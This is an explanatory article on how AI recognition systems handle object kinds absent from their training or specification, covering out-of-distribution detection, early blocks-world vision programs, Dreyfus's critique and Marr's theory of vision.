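# Can AI systems cope with kinds of object that were never specified in advance?

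## What it means to meet an object kind that was never specified

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recognise objects work from a list of kinds that people chose in advance. A programmer may write the list as rules, or it may come with the labelled pictures used to train a neural network. Either way, some kinds of object in the world are not on the list. Before electronic computers existed, people were already asking whether a machine could deal with a kind that nobody had specified.

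In November 2022 a programmer who blogs as "Rebel Science", quoted at length in *Programmer*, an article on the commentary site Mind Matters, wrote about a person from the Amazon who has never seen a bicycle. He granted that this person would not know what a bicycle is for, but said they would at once see its shape, size, colours and parts, and where it stands relative to other things. A deep neural network, he wrote, "cannot perceive this bicycle unless it has been previously trained to recognize it". Whether he was right depends on in what way the bicycle is new to the network and what the network is asked to do with it.

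### Two kinds of shift, and the closed list

A system's *training distribution* is the range of inputs its training examples were drawn from, including how often each kind of input occurs. If a system is trained on photographs of dogs and cats in gardens, dogs on grass are common in its training distribution and dogs on surfboards hardly occur. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it.

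Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two ways. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs on grass that is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. "Dog" is still the correct label. In *semantic shift*, the input belongs to a kind that was absent from the training categories, as when a network that knows only dogs and cats is shown a fox. The fox may look a good deal like a dog, but neither label is correct. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates both shifts with a car whose vision system was trained to recognise cars in daylight. The system faces covariate shift at night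 and semantic shift when it first encounters a bicycle.

Formal definitions of semantic shift differ somewhat. Tamang and colleagues count any change in P(Y|X), whatever happens to P(X). Wang and colleagues require P(X) to stay the same, which fits poorly with their own bicycle example, since a new kind of object brings new images with it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a change in P(Y) that in turn changes P(X). This seems the better definition, because "bicycle" had zero probability in training and now has a positive one. Yang and colleagues also note that a good system is usually expected to give the same label as before under covariate shift, but no label under semantic shift.

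A *closed-set system* must assign every input one label from a fixed list, so it cannot return "none of these". Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier to which users upload selfies. If the classifier is closed-set, it labels each selfie as a dish.

The arithmetic behind this is short. A typical network computes one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a network that knows only cars, pedestrians and dogs, the formula, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) gives for any number of classes, comes to

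p(car) = exp(car score) / [exp(car score) + exp(pedestrian score) + exp(dog score)]

and likewise for the other two. Suppose the network now receives a picture of a bicycle, and the wheels count somewhat towards "car". With invented scores of 4, 1 and 0 the result is:

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 |
| Dog | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 |

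The three probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, so the probability that should go to "bicycle" goes to the three listed kinds instead. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score, giving −6, −9 and −10, leaves the probabilities unchanged. As a result, a picture that matches "car" well and a picture that matches nothing well but is closest to "car" can both get a 94% probability of being a car.

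A neural network can confidently assign an input to one of its trained classes even when the input belongs to none of them. *GIM* (2020) demonstrates this with a network trained on three classes, which put points from a fourth in class 3 with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise and assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose.

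A network's outputs can still help distinguish new kinds of object from old ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top probability, though misleadingly high, tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so a threshold on it can catch some of them. Such detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gets 50%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector got 90% on random noise. Wang and colleagues got somewhat better results on small image collections by replacing the probability with the highest raw score, which keeps the overall size that softmax discards. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this advantage disappeared for the harder of two sets of unseen categories, where both methods scored about 75%.

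Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is misconceived. A classifier learns what separates its own classes from each other, but its training does not require it to learn what separates them from anything else. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A detector that measured how far the network's internal features were from those of the training images reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell dogs from cats. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

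The obvious fix is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another fix, training the network to be uncertain about a large set of outliers, improved detection on most of their tests of new kinds but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar kinds that merely looked different. So a designer may have to choose between detecting new kinds and recognizing familiar ones when their appearance changes.

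*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, a 2025 paper, confirms that perfect detection is impossible in general when the same input could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution, but its results suggest that real data may often be more favorable. It is certain only that a closed-set classifier must mislabel a new kind of object. Whether an additional mechanism can detect that the object is new has to be determined case by case.

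### Four meanings of "coping"

Coping with an unfamiliar object can mean at least four things, so mislabelling may not be the right failure to worry about. A system *registers* the object if it represents that something is there, whatever it is. It *flags* the object if it signals that the object fits no known category, which the technical literature calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It *acts suitably* if its response serves the task, whether or not it has a name for the object. It *identifies* the object if it names the new kind or learns it from a few examples.

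Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give the example of a kangaroo encountered by a driving system trained on city streets, and note that a recogniser may either misclassify an unseen object or ignore it entirely. If the system ignores the kangaroo, the car drives on as though the road were empty. If it mistakes the kangaroo for a pedestrian, it has failed to flag the animal as unfamiliar, but the car may still brake. Another car might flag the kangaroo correctly but respond unsuitably, by handing control to a driver who needs several seconds to look up. A third might avoid a collision by stopping for the obstacle without ever identifying it.

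So a system can pass one test and fail the next, and it need not pass them in order, since the car that brakes for a "pedestrian" acts suitably without having flagged anything. Rebel Science's claim that a network cannot *perceive* an object it was not trained on, such as his bicycle, is about registering. The softmax calculation instead supports a claim about identifying and a weaker one about flagging. A picture classifier's label is poor evidence about registering, because the classifier returns a label even for random noise. Its wrong label for a bicycle therefore does not show whether it has represented an object.

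### The argument from the fixed list

The general argument that machines must fail here does not depend on softmax, or on learning. It runs as follows.

1. A system with a fixed specification, meaning categories and rules that its designers wrote down before it ran, responds to an object only through those categories.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the kinds of object in the world.
3. So the system will sooner or later meet an object whose kind is not among its categories.
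4. To such an object it has no suitable response, except by luck.

Step 2 is hard to deny, and Turing (1950) accepted something very like it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He considered a rule to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, and asked what to do if a fault makes both show together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some further difficulty later, and he agreed that rules of conduct to cover every eventuality appear to be impossible. His example also shows why simply adding a rule for "everything else" does not avoid the problem. A default such as stopping provides a response to every unlisted object, but it will not suit every one of them.

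Turing did not think the argument above showed that people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature. Something can obey laws of behaviour completely even if nobody has written it a rule for each situation. A fixed mechanism is therefore not the same as a fixed list of responses, and step 1 of the argument moves rather quickly from one to the other.

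The best-known early form of the argument is Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed. In a memoir that Turing dates to 1842, she wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". René Descartes had argued similarly in 1637 that machines might match us in some things but would inevitably fail in others, and so reveal that they did not act from understanding. Lovelace's version was the first about a programmable computer. She did not mention bicycles, but her remark applies directly to them. If the Engine does only what someone knew how to order, then nobody has given it an order for an object that nobody had in mind. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whom Rebel Science cites, later pressed a related point against the AI programs of his day.

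Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark does not rule out machines that learn; she had no evidence for them from the machines she knew of. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine could learn, the Engine could in principle have imitated it, given enough storage and speed. He answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can "never take us by surprise", by saying that machines often surprised him. He argued that people wrongly assume they know all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know the fact. Likewise, a designer can write a machine's rules without foreseeing everything that follows from them.

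The reply that programs can surprise their authors does not show that they can cope with unfamiliar objects, because an unforeseen response may be a bad one, as when a car swerves at a paper bag. The reply also needs a reason to expect good responses. Learning is more promising, because the designer no longer has to write the rules. But the training examples then partly determine which objects the system can handle, as the list did before. If the labels are also fixed, as in the food classifier, the system still has no correct label for the selfie.

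### The reply from shared parts

The standard counter-argument attacks step 1 by asking what the categories are categories *of*.

1. A fixed specification may contain categories of parts and properties, such as surfaces, edge junctions or graspable shapes, instead of categories of whole objects.
2. New kinds of object are mostly old parts in a new arrangement.
3. So the categories of such a system will usually apply to a new kind, although no category applies to it as a whole.
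4. So the system may have a suitable response to an object that nobody listed.

The idea is attractive because a short list of parts covers a very long list of objects, most of which the list's author never thought of. Twenty kinds of part yield 4,845 different sets of four, and the parts in each set can be put together in many ways. David Marr's theory of vision, in which the eye recovers surfaces before the mind names anything, is one worked-out version of the idea.

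The Mind Matters commentator applies the same argument to the person from the Amazon. Rebel Science had conceded that this person would not know what the bicycle is for. The commentator thinks he conceded too much, because the bicycle has wheels, a seat, steering handles, pedals and probably a basket, and someone who knows what it is to roll, sit and carry could work out most of its use. The commentator does not apply this argument to neural networks. But if parts help a human observer this much, it is an open question whether a network has anything like them.

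There is some evidence that networks process new kinds of object partly through features they share with familiar ones. Wang and colleagues trained a network on four of the ten categories in a standard set of small photographs, then recorded the strongest activation at successive depths as it processed the other six. The activations were largely the same as for familiar categories in the early layers and differed only in later ones. Early layers of such networks respond to edges and textures, which the new categories share with the old. This fits the argument that a system can handle a new object through its familiar parts, though similar activation levels don't show that the network has a usable description of a part such as a wheel. The overlap also helps explain why it is difficult to flag new objects, because the more features they share with familiar ones, the fewer differences there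 are to detect.

The value of the reply depends partly on which parts suffice. If the parts are as large as whole wheels and handlebars, the list of parts is another fixed list, and the original argument applies again to any object made of something else. If they are too small, the reply becomes trivial. Every digital photograph consists of familiar pixels, but storing pixel values does not enable a program to cope with bicycles. Between these extremes are parts common enough to cover new objects and informative enough to act on. Which parts these are presumably depends on the task, since a robot hand must find places to grip, while a car must detect which space is occupied.

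Recognising an object's parts is often not enough to tell how it behaves, what it is for or whether it is dangerous, because these depend on the whole object or on facts outside it. The commentator admits that the newcomer might be puzzled at first about how a bicycle stays upright, and would understand only on seeing someone ride. Inspecting the wheels and pedals of a parked bicycle does not show that it balances when it moves. This may not matter for a task that needs only the object's shape and position, but it does matter for one that needs a forecast of what the object will do next.

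### How much novelty, and new to whom

An object can be unfamiliar to different degrees, and success with a slightly new picture is weak evidence that a system can handle a wholly new situation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before, and distinguishes four degrees of it.

At the lowest degree, a system does not generalise at all. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game is at this degree however well it plays, because it faces no uncertainty. *Local generalisation*, or robustness, means handling new examples from a known distribution, such as further photographs of cats and dogs after training on many of them. *Broad generalisation*, or flexibility, means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including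 situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. *Extreme generalisation* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only living things had reached this degree, and that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad one. A car whose software has no concept of a bicycle would need at least broad generalisation to cope with one in front of it. Many impressive test scores for image classifiers are evidence of local generalisation.

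At each of these degrees, whether an object kind is new also depends on whose experience counts. *System-centric generalisation* is a learning system's ability to handle things it has not met. *Developer-aware generalisation* is its ability to handle things that neither it nor its developer has met. Suppose an engineer who knows about kangaroos writes a rule to brake for any large hopping body, and the car then stops for its first kangaroo. The car has shown system-centric but not developer-aware generalisation, because the engineer had done the generalising in advance.

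The stricter measure is the one that bears on Lovelace's remark, since she was writing about what the people who give the orders know. It is also much harder to apply, because an examiner has to find objects or tasks that the developers did not anticipate. Chollet complained that benchmarks made of many tasks fail on this point, because developers know the tasks beforehand and can prepare for each. He designed his test, ARC, with this in mind. His definition applies to systems "either learning or static", so even a hand-written program with fixed rules could in principle qualify, provided its rules were about the right things.

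## Blocks-world vision programs, 1963 to 1980

The first programs that interpreted pictures of solid objects worked in a "blocks world", usually a table top with plain, flat-faced blocks on it. Programmers wrote every category by hand, and none of the programs learned from examples, so a reader can work out what assumptions each program relied on and whether they were about kinds of object or about parts. Mackworth (1975), in *How to See a Simple World*, reviewed the main programs and constructed drawings that they would misinterpret. He found most of these errors by reading the published accounts, without running the programs, so they show flaws in the methods as described.

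### Three stored solids, and none

Lawrence Roberts built the earliest of these programs for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963). One part of the program reduced a photograph to a line drawing, and another interpreted the drawing using three stored solids: a cube, a rectangular wedge and a hexagonal prism. The program could stretch each solid along its axes, rotate it, move it, and join several of them face to face.

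Trying every combination from every viewpoint would have taken far too long, so the program first looked for promising groups of lines. It started by searching for a corner surrounded by three convex polygons with three, four or six sides, like the faces of the three solids. Failing that, it tried a line with such a polygon on each side, then a polygon with one extra line from a corner, and finally any point where three lines met. It compared each group with the cube, the wedge and the prism, in that order, and paired corners of the solid with corners in the drawing.

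The program then had to find R, the transformation that stretches, turns and moves the stored solid. It already knew P, the transformation by which the camera projects the result onto the picture. The combined transformation, H = RP, takes the solid straight to the drawing. Four pairs of corners are enough to calculate H, and R = HP⁻¹ then gives the object's shape and position, apart from its distance from the camera. The program worked out the distance by assuming that the object stood on the ground. If the corners fitted badly, it rejected the solid and went on searching; otherwise, it removed the lines it had explained and started again on the remainder.

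Roberts's program could stretch and join its three solids to handle many objects he had never listed. A plank is a stretched cube, and an L-shaped block is two stretched cubes joined. But a pyramid is not a stretched version of any of the three solids, so the program had no model to fit to it.

The program could also fail on objects made entirely of stored parts. Mackworth traced its steps on a drawing of a wedge sitting on a brick and concluded that it would fail to interpret the drawing. Each group of lines the search picks out suggests a solid that does not fit. Three other lines would have led to the right solid, but they do not meet at a single corner, and the search considers only lines grouped around corners. This is a problem for the argument that shared parts let a system handle new objects, because a system that has the right parts on its list must still find them in the picture.

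Adolfo Guzmán's SEE (1968), also written at MIT, grouped the regions of a line drawing into bodies without using stored models of solids. It relied on the junctions where lines meet. At a FORK, where three lines meet and every angle is under 180 degrees, SEE linked each pair of regions. At an ARROW, where one of the three angles is over 180 degrees, it placed a single link across the middle line. It withheld a link across a line if the junction at the other end suggested that one surface was hiding another. On a second pass, it merged regions that had enough links between them, normally two.

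In a simple case, a cube has three visible faces that meet at a FORK, which links every pair of them. Each inner line runs from the FORK to an ARROW, which adds a second link between the faces on either side of the line. Every pair of faces then has two links, so SEE outputs one body.

The same rules group the two visible faces of a pyramid, which Roberts's program could not model, and the faces of many irregular blocks that have no name. SEE was what researchers later called *class-agnostic*, meaning that it worked on an object without using its category. In terms of the four tests, it could register an unfamiliar block but not identify it. It reported only which regions belonged together, not the shape of the body or the nature of its edges.

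SEE also tended to treat a hole in an object as a separate object. Some of its rules worked only if the program was told which region was the background, and adding one block behind the scene could make them fail. A drawing of a simple house can be read as a single body, a pyramid on top of a brick, or two wedges side by side, but SEE produced only the single-body reading. It also found bodies in drawings that could not depict any flat-faced solid. Guzmán kept adding rules to handle exceptions, which Mackworth took as a sign of a basic flaw. SEE drew conclusions about whole bodies from how a few lines looked, without first working out what the lines represented.

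### Line labelling

David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain independently supplied that missing step in 1971. In their scheme each line in a drawing stands for one of three sorts of edge:

- A *convex* edge, marked +, is one where two visible faces bend away from the viewer, like the near edge of a box.
- A *concave* edge, marked −, is one where two visible faces bend towards the viewer, like the line where a box meets the table.
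- An *occluding* edge, marked with an arrowhead, has a nearer surface on one side that hides part of whatever is on the other. The nearer surface is on the right as one moves along the arrow.

Since the arrow can point either way, a line has four possible labels. Huffman and Clowes considered only corners where three flat faces meet, and drawings whose junctions have two or three lines. Four labels give 4² = 16 conceivable labellings for a junction of two lines and 4³ = 64 for a junction of three. Hardly any of these can come from a real scene:

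| Junction | Arrangement of lines | Conceivable | Possible | The possible labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Two lines | 16 | 6 | Both occluding (2 ways); one occluding and one convex (2); one occluding and one concave (2) |
| FORK | Three lines, every angle under 180° | 64 | 5 | All convex; all concave; one concave and two occluding (3 ways) |
| ARROW | Three lines, one angle over 180° | 64 | 3 | Convex shaft, occluding barbs; convex shaft, concave barbs; concave shaft, convex barbs |
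| T | Three lines, two of them in a straight line | 64 | 4 | Occluding crossbar, with any label on the stem |

That leaves 18 of the 208 labellings. The procedure interprets a drawing by choosing one of the 18 for each junction so that every line has the same label at both ends.

A cube with three visible faces is simple enough to work through by hand. It has a FORK in the middle and six junctions around the outline, alternating between ARROWs and Ls. Each line of the FORK is the shaft of one ARROW.

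1. No possible ARROW has an occluding shaft, so no line of the FORK is occluding. This removes three of the FORK's five labellings and leaves "all convex" and "all concave".
2. Suppose the FORK is all concave. Then every ARROW has a concave shaft and so has convex barbs. Each L, whose two lines are barbs of neighbouring ARROWs, would then have two convex lines. No such L is possible, so the FORK is all convex.
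3. An ARROW with a convex shaft has either two occluding barbs or two concave ones. If two ARROWs both had concave barbs, the L between them would have two concave lines, which is also impossible.
4. So at most one ARROW has concave barbs, and all other outline lines are occluding, with their arrows running clockwise.

Four labellings remain. If no ARROW has concave barbs, the cube is hanging free in front of the background. If the lowest ARROW has concave barbs, the cube is standing on a table, assuming the drawing shows it from above. In the other two labellings, the cube is attached to a wall on one side or the other. A person would probably assume the cube is on a table, but all four labellings are correct readings of the lines.

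These steps don't depend on the object being a cube. A lopsided block that nobody has seen before gets the same four labellings if its drawing has the same junctions. The parts it shares with the cube are its corners.

Line labelling also explains why SEE worked as often as it did. If every body is convex and touching blocks are treated as slightly separated, each L, FORK and ARROW has only one possible labelling. Mackworth showed that SEE's links then fall exactly on the convex edges, which join faces of the same body. Guzmán had in effect assumed that all bodies were convex, and SEE failed on concave ones.

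A drawing with no consistent labelling cannot show a solid of the permitted sort, so the procedure has a rough way to flag drawings of anything else. It rejects a figure resembling the "devil's pitchfork", a well-known drawing whose prongs cannot all belong to one solid object. But it accepts the Penrose triangle, which is also impossible with flat faces, because it does not check that surfaces are flat. It can also produce a wrong labelling of an ordinary cube alongside the right ones.

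### Waltz's filter and Kanade's sheets

David Waltz opens his thesis, *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (1972), by asking how people see the shapes of unfamiliar objects. He wanted a program that could deal with such objects, so he needed a vocabulary that could describe them. He extended Huffman and Clowes's vocabulary by adding shadow edges and cracks, which are flat joins such as the line between two blocks pushed together. This gave seven labels for a line, and an L junction, where two lines meet, had 49 conceivable labellings, of which 9 were possible. He then subdivided the labels according to whether an edge separates two bodies and whether the surfaces on each side are lit, in shadow or facing away from the light. Mackworth counts 53 line labels and 3,256 possible junction labellings in the final version.

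With so many possibilities at each junction, a search through whole interpretations looked hopeless. Waltz therefore wrote a filter to shorten the lists before the search began:

1. Give each junction the full list of labellings for its type.
2. Remove any that local evidence rules out, such as the relative brightness of two regions.
3. Check each remaining labelling against the neighbouring junctions. If some neighbour has no labelling that gives the shared line the same label, remove it.
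4. Since each removal may leave a labelling elsewhere without a match, repeat step 3 until nothing more can be removed.

On the cube above, with the simpler catalogue, the filter would first discard the FORK labellings with occluding lines, for the reason given in the first step of the example. It never has to build a complete interpretation along the way.

Waltz expected to need the full search after filtering. He was amazed to find that in the first few scenes he tried, the filter alone left a single label for every line. In more complicated scenes a few lines stayed ambiguous, and Waltz himself could not tell how some of them should be labeled. The filter's running time grew in proportion to the number of lines, whereas a search's running time might grow exponentially.

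The extra labels had made the task easier, because a more exact description of an edge is compatible with fewer descriptions of its neighbours. Waltz estimated that on the boundary between the blocks and the table, the fraction of labellings that could occur fell from about 18% to under 2%. Here a longer specification led to faster and more definite answers, although the argument from the fixed list suggests that a hand-written specification becomes unmanageable as it grows. Waltz was clear that the longer list was still a specification. He compared the list of possible junctions to a dictionary, whose range "defines the universe of the program".

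These programs also assumed that every surface belongs to a solid. A folded sheet of paper does not fit this assumption, nor does an open cardboard box whose sides have negligible thickness. In *A Theory of Origami World*, Kanade (1980) let surfaces stand alone as objects, while keeping the same four labels as Huffman and Clowes. Because this allowed more labellings, he filtered surface orientations as well as junction labels, so that a labelling had to be consistent with a set of tilted planes. Every Huffman–Clowes labelling is also a labelling in the Origami world, so solid blocks are a special case.

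Kanade's change made it possible to handle many new objects without adding any new kind of object. In a sequel, *Recovery of the Three-Dimensional Shape of an Object from a Single View* (1981), he combined the Origami labels with regularities in the image to help select the most probable shape. From one image of a box or a chair, his method recovered the three-dimensional shape and drew the object as it would look from other directions.

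### Curves, missing lines and photographs

All these programs had narrow limits, and those of the junction programs came from their assumptions about edges and surfaces. The two sides of a mug's outline, for example, are places where a smooth surface curves out of sight, not edges where faces meet, and the junction table has no entry for the points where such lines end. On other curved objects, a line can be convex at one end and occluding at the other, which breaks the rule that each line keeps one label. An unfamiliar polyhedron was therefore much easier for these programs than a familiar mug. Waltz saw no particular problem in extending his methods to cylinders, spheres and cones. For furniture and tools, he proposed simplified "envelopes" that would keep an object's gross form, but he thought this would have to wait until programs could reconstruct the hidden parts of a scene.

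A missing line causes errors by changing a junction's type. If a FORK loses one line, it becomes an L, and the program looks up the wrong list. Gilbert Falk's INTERPRET (1972), which recognised nine solids of fixed size, tried to repair such gaps before it identified any objects. Mackworth gives the example of an L-shaped beam with one line missing. Falk's repair rule finds two places where a line might go but provides no way to choose between them. Line labelling shows that something is missing, because the incomplete drawing has no consistent labelling, but adding either line makes the drawing consistent. Only a comparison with the stored solids favours the right line, so knowledge of object kinds was useful when the evidence was incomplete.

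Programs that worked from photographs usually had incomplete evidence. In *Computer Recognition of Prismatic Solids* (1970), Griffith studied how to find the real straight edges in a scene despite blurring, noise and gradual changes of brightness across a face. This was a research problem in itself, even for plain blocks. Roberts had started from photographs, but Mackworth judged that line-finding procedures as simple as Roberts's would not usually produce a drawing complete enough for the second half of the program. Waltz considered simple cases of missing lines, but his program mostly required every edge to be visible, even inside the shadows cast by a single lamp. By 1975 nobody had connected it to a program that read real pictures.

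### SHRDLU and the steeple

Terry Winograd used the blocks world to study language. His program SHRDLU, described in his 1971 MIT thesis, took typed English and moved blocks with a simulated arm in a simulated scene. In the best-known sample dialogue, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU prints that it understands. It then prints that there are none when the user asks whether there are any steeples, and builds one when told to.

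Winograd had not given SHRDLU a category for steeples, but after a user defined the word in one sentence, the program could both search for steeples and build them. This is the reply from shared parts at its most successful. But the user had made the task easier by dividing the steeple into parts that the program already had words for. Winograd had also entered every object in the scene as data, so SHRDLU never had to register or flag an unlisted one. The dialogue shows that a program can identify a new kind when someone defines it in familiar terms, but a person who comes across a bicycle in the forest gets no such definition.

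### Dreyfus's critique

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT and later at Berkeley, thought such successes were misleading. He first made his case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a RAND Corporation paper, and developed it in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A new introduction to the 1979 edition discussed the blocks world directly.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the MIT laboratory, had admitted that what researchers called a *micro-world* was a kind of fairyland, and that most statements about it would be false of the real world. They hoped to build up a collection of micro-worlds and gradually make them more realistic. Dreyfus replied that the everyday world is not a collection of micro-worlds. To understand "the world of business", for example, one must already understand promises, wanting things and getting on with others. Because each such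 area of life draws on the whole, he argued, a domain that makes no reference to the rest is not a small piece of the everyday world.

A user could tell the program SHRDLU that she owned the blue pyramid, and it would then answer questions about what she owned. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, remarked in 1977 that the program only checked whether an object had the tag "owned" and did not understand ownership. Dreyfus quoted the remark with approval. Ownership involves buying, lending, stealing and much else that SHRDLU's world of blocks did not include.

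A second argument, from the earlier texts, is about recognition. Many programs of the 1960s classified a pattern by checking it against a list of traits. Dreyfus held that people usually do not recognise things this way, and often could not supply the list. He compared recognition to hearing a tune, where a note gets its value from the melody and the listener does not identify the notes separately before looking up the melody. He thought people likewise see a new thing as similar to a typical example without first breaking it into features.

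Both rest on a claim about relevance. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its past races and its jockey. Dreyfus observed that occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner, decides the race. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, yet an experienced bettor who hears one sees at once that it matters. Dreyfus's explanation was that people have needs and bodies and are already involved in a situation, so some things stand out to them. He applied the same point to chairs, arguing that a description of wood and angles will not pick them out, because a chair is something to sit on, and this depends on how human knees bend and on customs involving tables, meals and work.

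### The replies

Papert answered Dreyfus's 1965 paper in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of misdescribing programs and treating early weaknesses as permanent, and he pointed out that an MIT chess program had since beaten Dreyfus. This is a fair reply to the word "can't", since the failure of a few programs does not prove that every program will fail. But it gives no reason to expect blocks-world methods to work outside the blocks world.

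Mackworth's review gives a better defence of the strategy. He agreed that the world is not made of flat-faced objects, but argued that blocks are the simplest case that still involves everything essential to interpreting a scene, including projection, lighting, support and one object hiding another. Once programs could handle these together, researchers could go on to "the fuzzy world of teddy bears". In *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems* (1976) he added that such programs promised a better account of how people interpret drawings of blocks than the psychological theories of the time. The strategy works if the rest of the world can be added later, as engineers add friction to an idealised machine. Waltz was able to add shadows in this way, and Kanade sheets. But both additions concern geometry and light, while Dreyfus's main examples concern purposes.

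In the mid-1970s Minsky proposed the *frame* as an answer to the problem of relevance. A frame is a stored outline of a typical situation, such as a birthday party, with slots for the details and default values to fill them. A program can use it to determine which facts to look for. Dreyfus objected that the program must first choose the right frame, which is itself a judgement of relevance. Mackworth, a vision researcher, raised much the same difficulty. He called relevance "perhaps the archetypal artificial intelligence problem", and it appeared in vision as soon as Roberts's program had to decide which lines to explain first and with which solid. He thought that by 1975 researchers had made reasonable progress in representing knowledge, but much less in deciding when to use which piece of it.

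The junction programs answer part of the critique. They have no list of traits for each kind of object, and they recover the shapes of blocks that nobody specified in advance. The labelling procedure also slightly resembles Dreyfus's account of the melody, because a junction on its own is ambiguous and what a line stands for depends on the rest of the drawing. In the cube, for example, the FORK could be identified as convex only because of Ls at the edge of the picture. The resemblance is limited, however, because the program identifies each junction as a FORK or an L before it considers the whole drawing.

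These programs do not show how a system could work out what is relevant, because their designers decided that in advance. Huffman and Clowes chose edges, and Waltz added shadows. Kanade's method could recover the shape of a chair from one picture, which a robot might use to avoid bumping into it. But the robot would need to know what a chair is for in order to offer it to a tired visitor.

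## Describing surfaces before naming objects

David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT in the 1970s, thought that vision could describe the shape of a chair without any knowledge of what chairs are for. He set out the theory in *Vision* (1982).

Marr started from physics. The brightness of each point in an image depends on the shape of the visible surfaces, how much light they reflect, the lighting, and where the viewer stands. Early vision has to separate these four factors. The laws that relate them to brightness are the same for a teapot as for a machine nobody has seen before, so a visual process that relies only on facts about matter in general should recover the surfaces of an unlisted object as well as those of a listed one. Marr's specification is also fixed in advance, but it consists of facts about matter and light, and kinds of object come in only at the end.

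### From image to object model

Marr divided the work into a series of descriptions, each computed from the one before:

1. The *image* is an array of brightness values, one for each point.
2. The *primal sketch* records where brightness changes and how the changes are arranged, as edge segments, blobs, line endings and groups of these.
3. The *2½-D sketch* records roughly how far away each visible patch of surface is, which way it tilts, and where distance or tilt changes abruptly.
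4. The *3-D model* describes the object's shape as an arrangement of axes with simple volumes attached, in coordinates fixed to the object itself.

The 2½-D sketch gets its name because it contains more than a flat picture but less than a solid object. It covers only the surfaces in view, and it changes when the viewer moves. A bicycle therefore has different 2½-D sketches from the front and from the side. Marr thought this made the sketch unsuitable for recognition, so he added the 3-D model. But a system that only needs to avoid the bicycle could stop at the 2½-D sketch. The line-labelling programs had already recovered the tilt of surfaces from drawings of blocks, and Marr wanted to do the same from ordinary images of anything.

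### Depth from two viewpoints

Stereo vision is the clearest example of how depth can come from geometry alone. Suppose two cameras with focal length f stand side by side, a distance B apart. A point at depth Z, and a distance X to the right of the left camera, appears fX/Z to the right of centre in the left picture and f(X − B)/Z in the right picture. The difference between these positions is the *disparity*, fB/Z, and rearranging gives

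depth = focal length × baseline / disparity

where the baseline is B. Take a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 m. If a bicycle's handlebar has a disparity of 42 pixels, its depth is 700 × 0.12 / 42 = 2 m. If the rear wheel has a disparity of 28 pixels, it is 3 m away. Nothing in the calculation depends on the object being a bicycle.

The method gets less accurate with distance. If the measured disparity is one pixel too small, the handlebar seems to be at 2.05 m, which hardly matters. A point 20 m away has a disparity of only 4.2 pixels, so the same error puts it at about 26 m.

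The system must first match the points in one picture to those in the other, which is much harder than applying the formula. Four identical dots in each picture allow 16 pairings, of which only four are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio used two facts about matter to find the correct ones. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot should normally have one partner. Matter also forms cohesive objects with mostly smooth surfaces, so disparity should change gradually except at the objects' edges.

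Marr gave a short argument that these rules are enough. Suppose black dots cover a tenth of the positions on a white surface. At the correct disparity, every dot matches, which gives about 100 matches in every 1,000 positions. At a wrong disparity, dots match only by coincidence, which gives about 10 in every 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1). Over a large enough patch of surface, this difference makes the correct depth easy to pick out.

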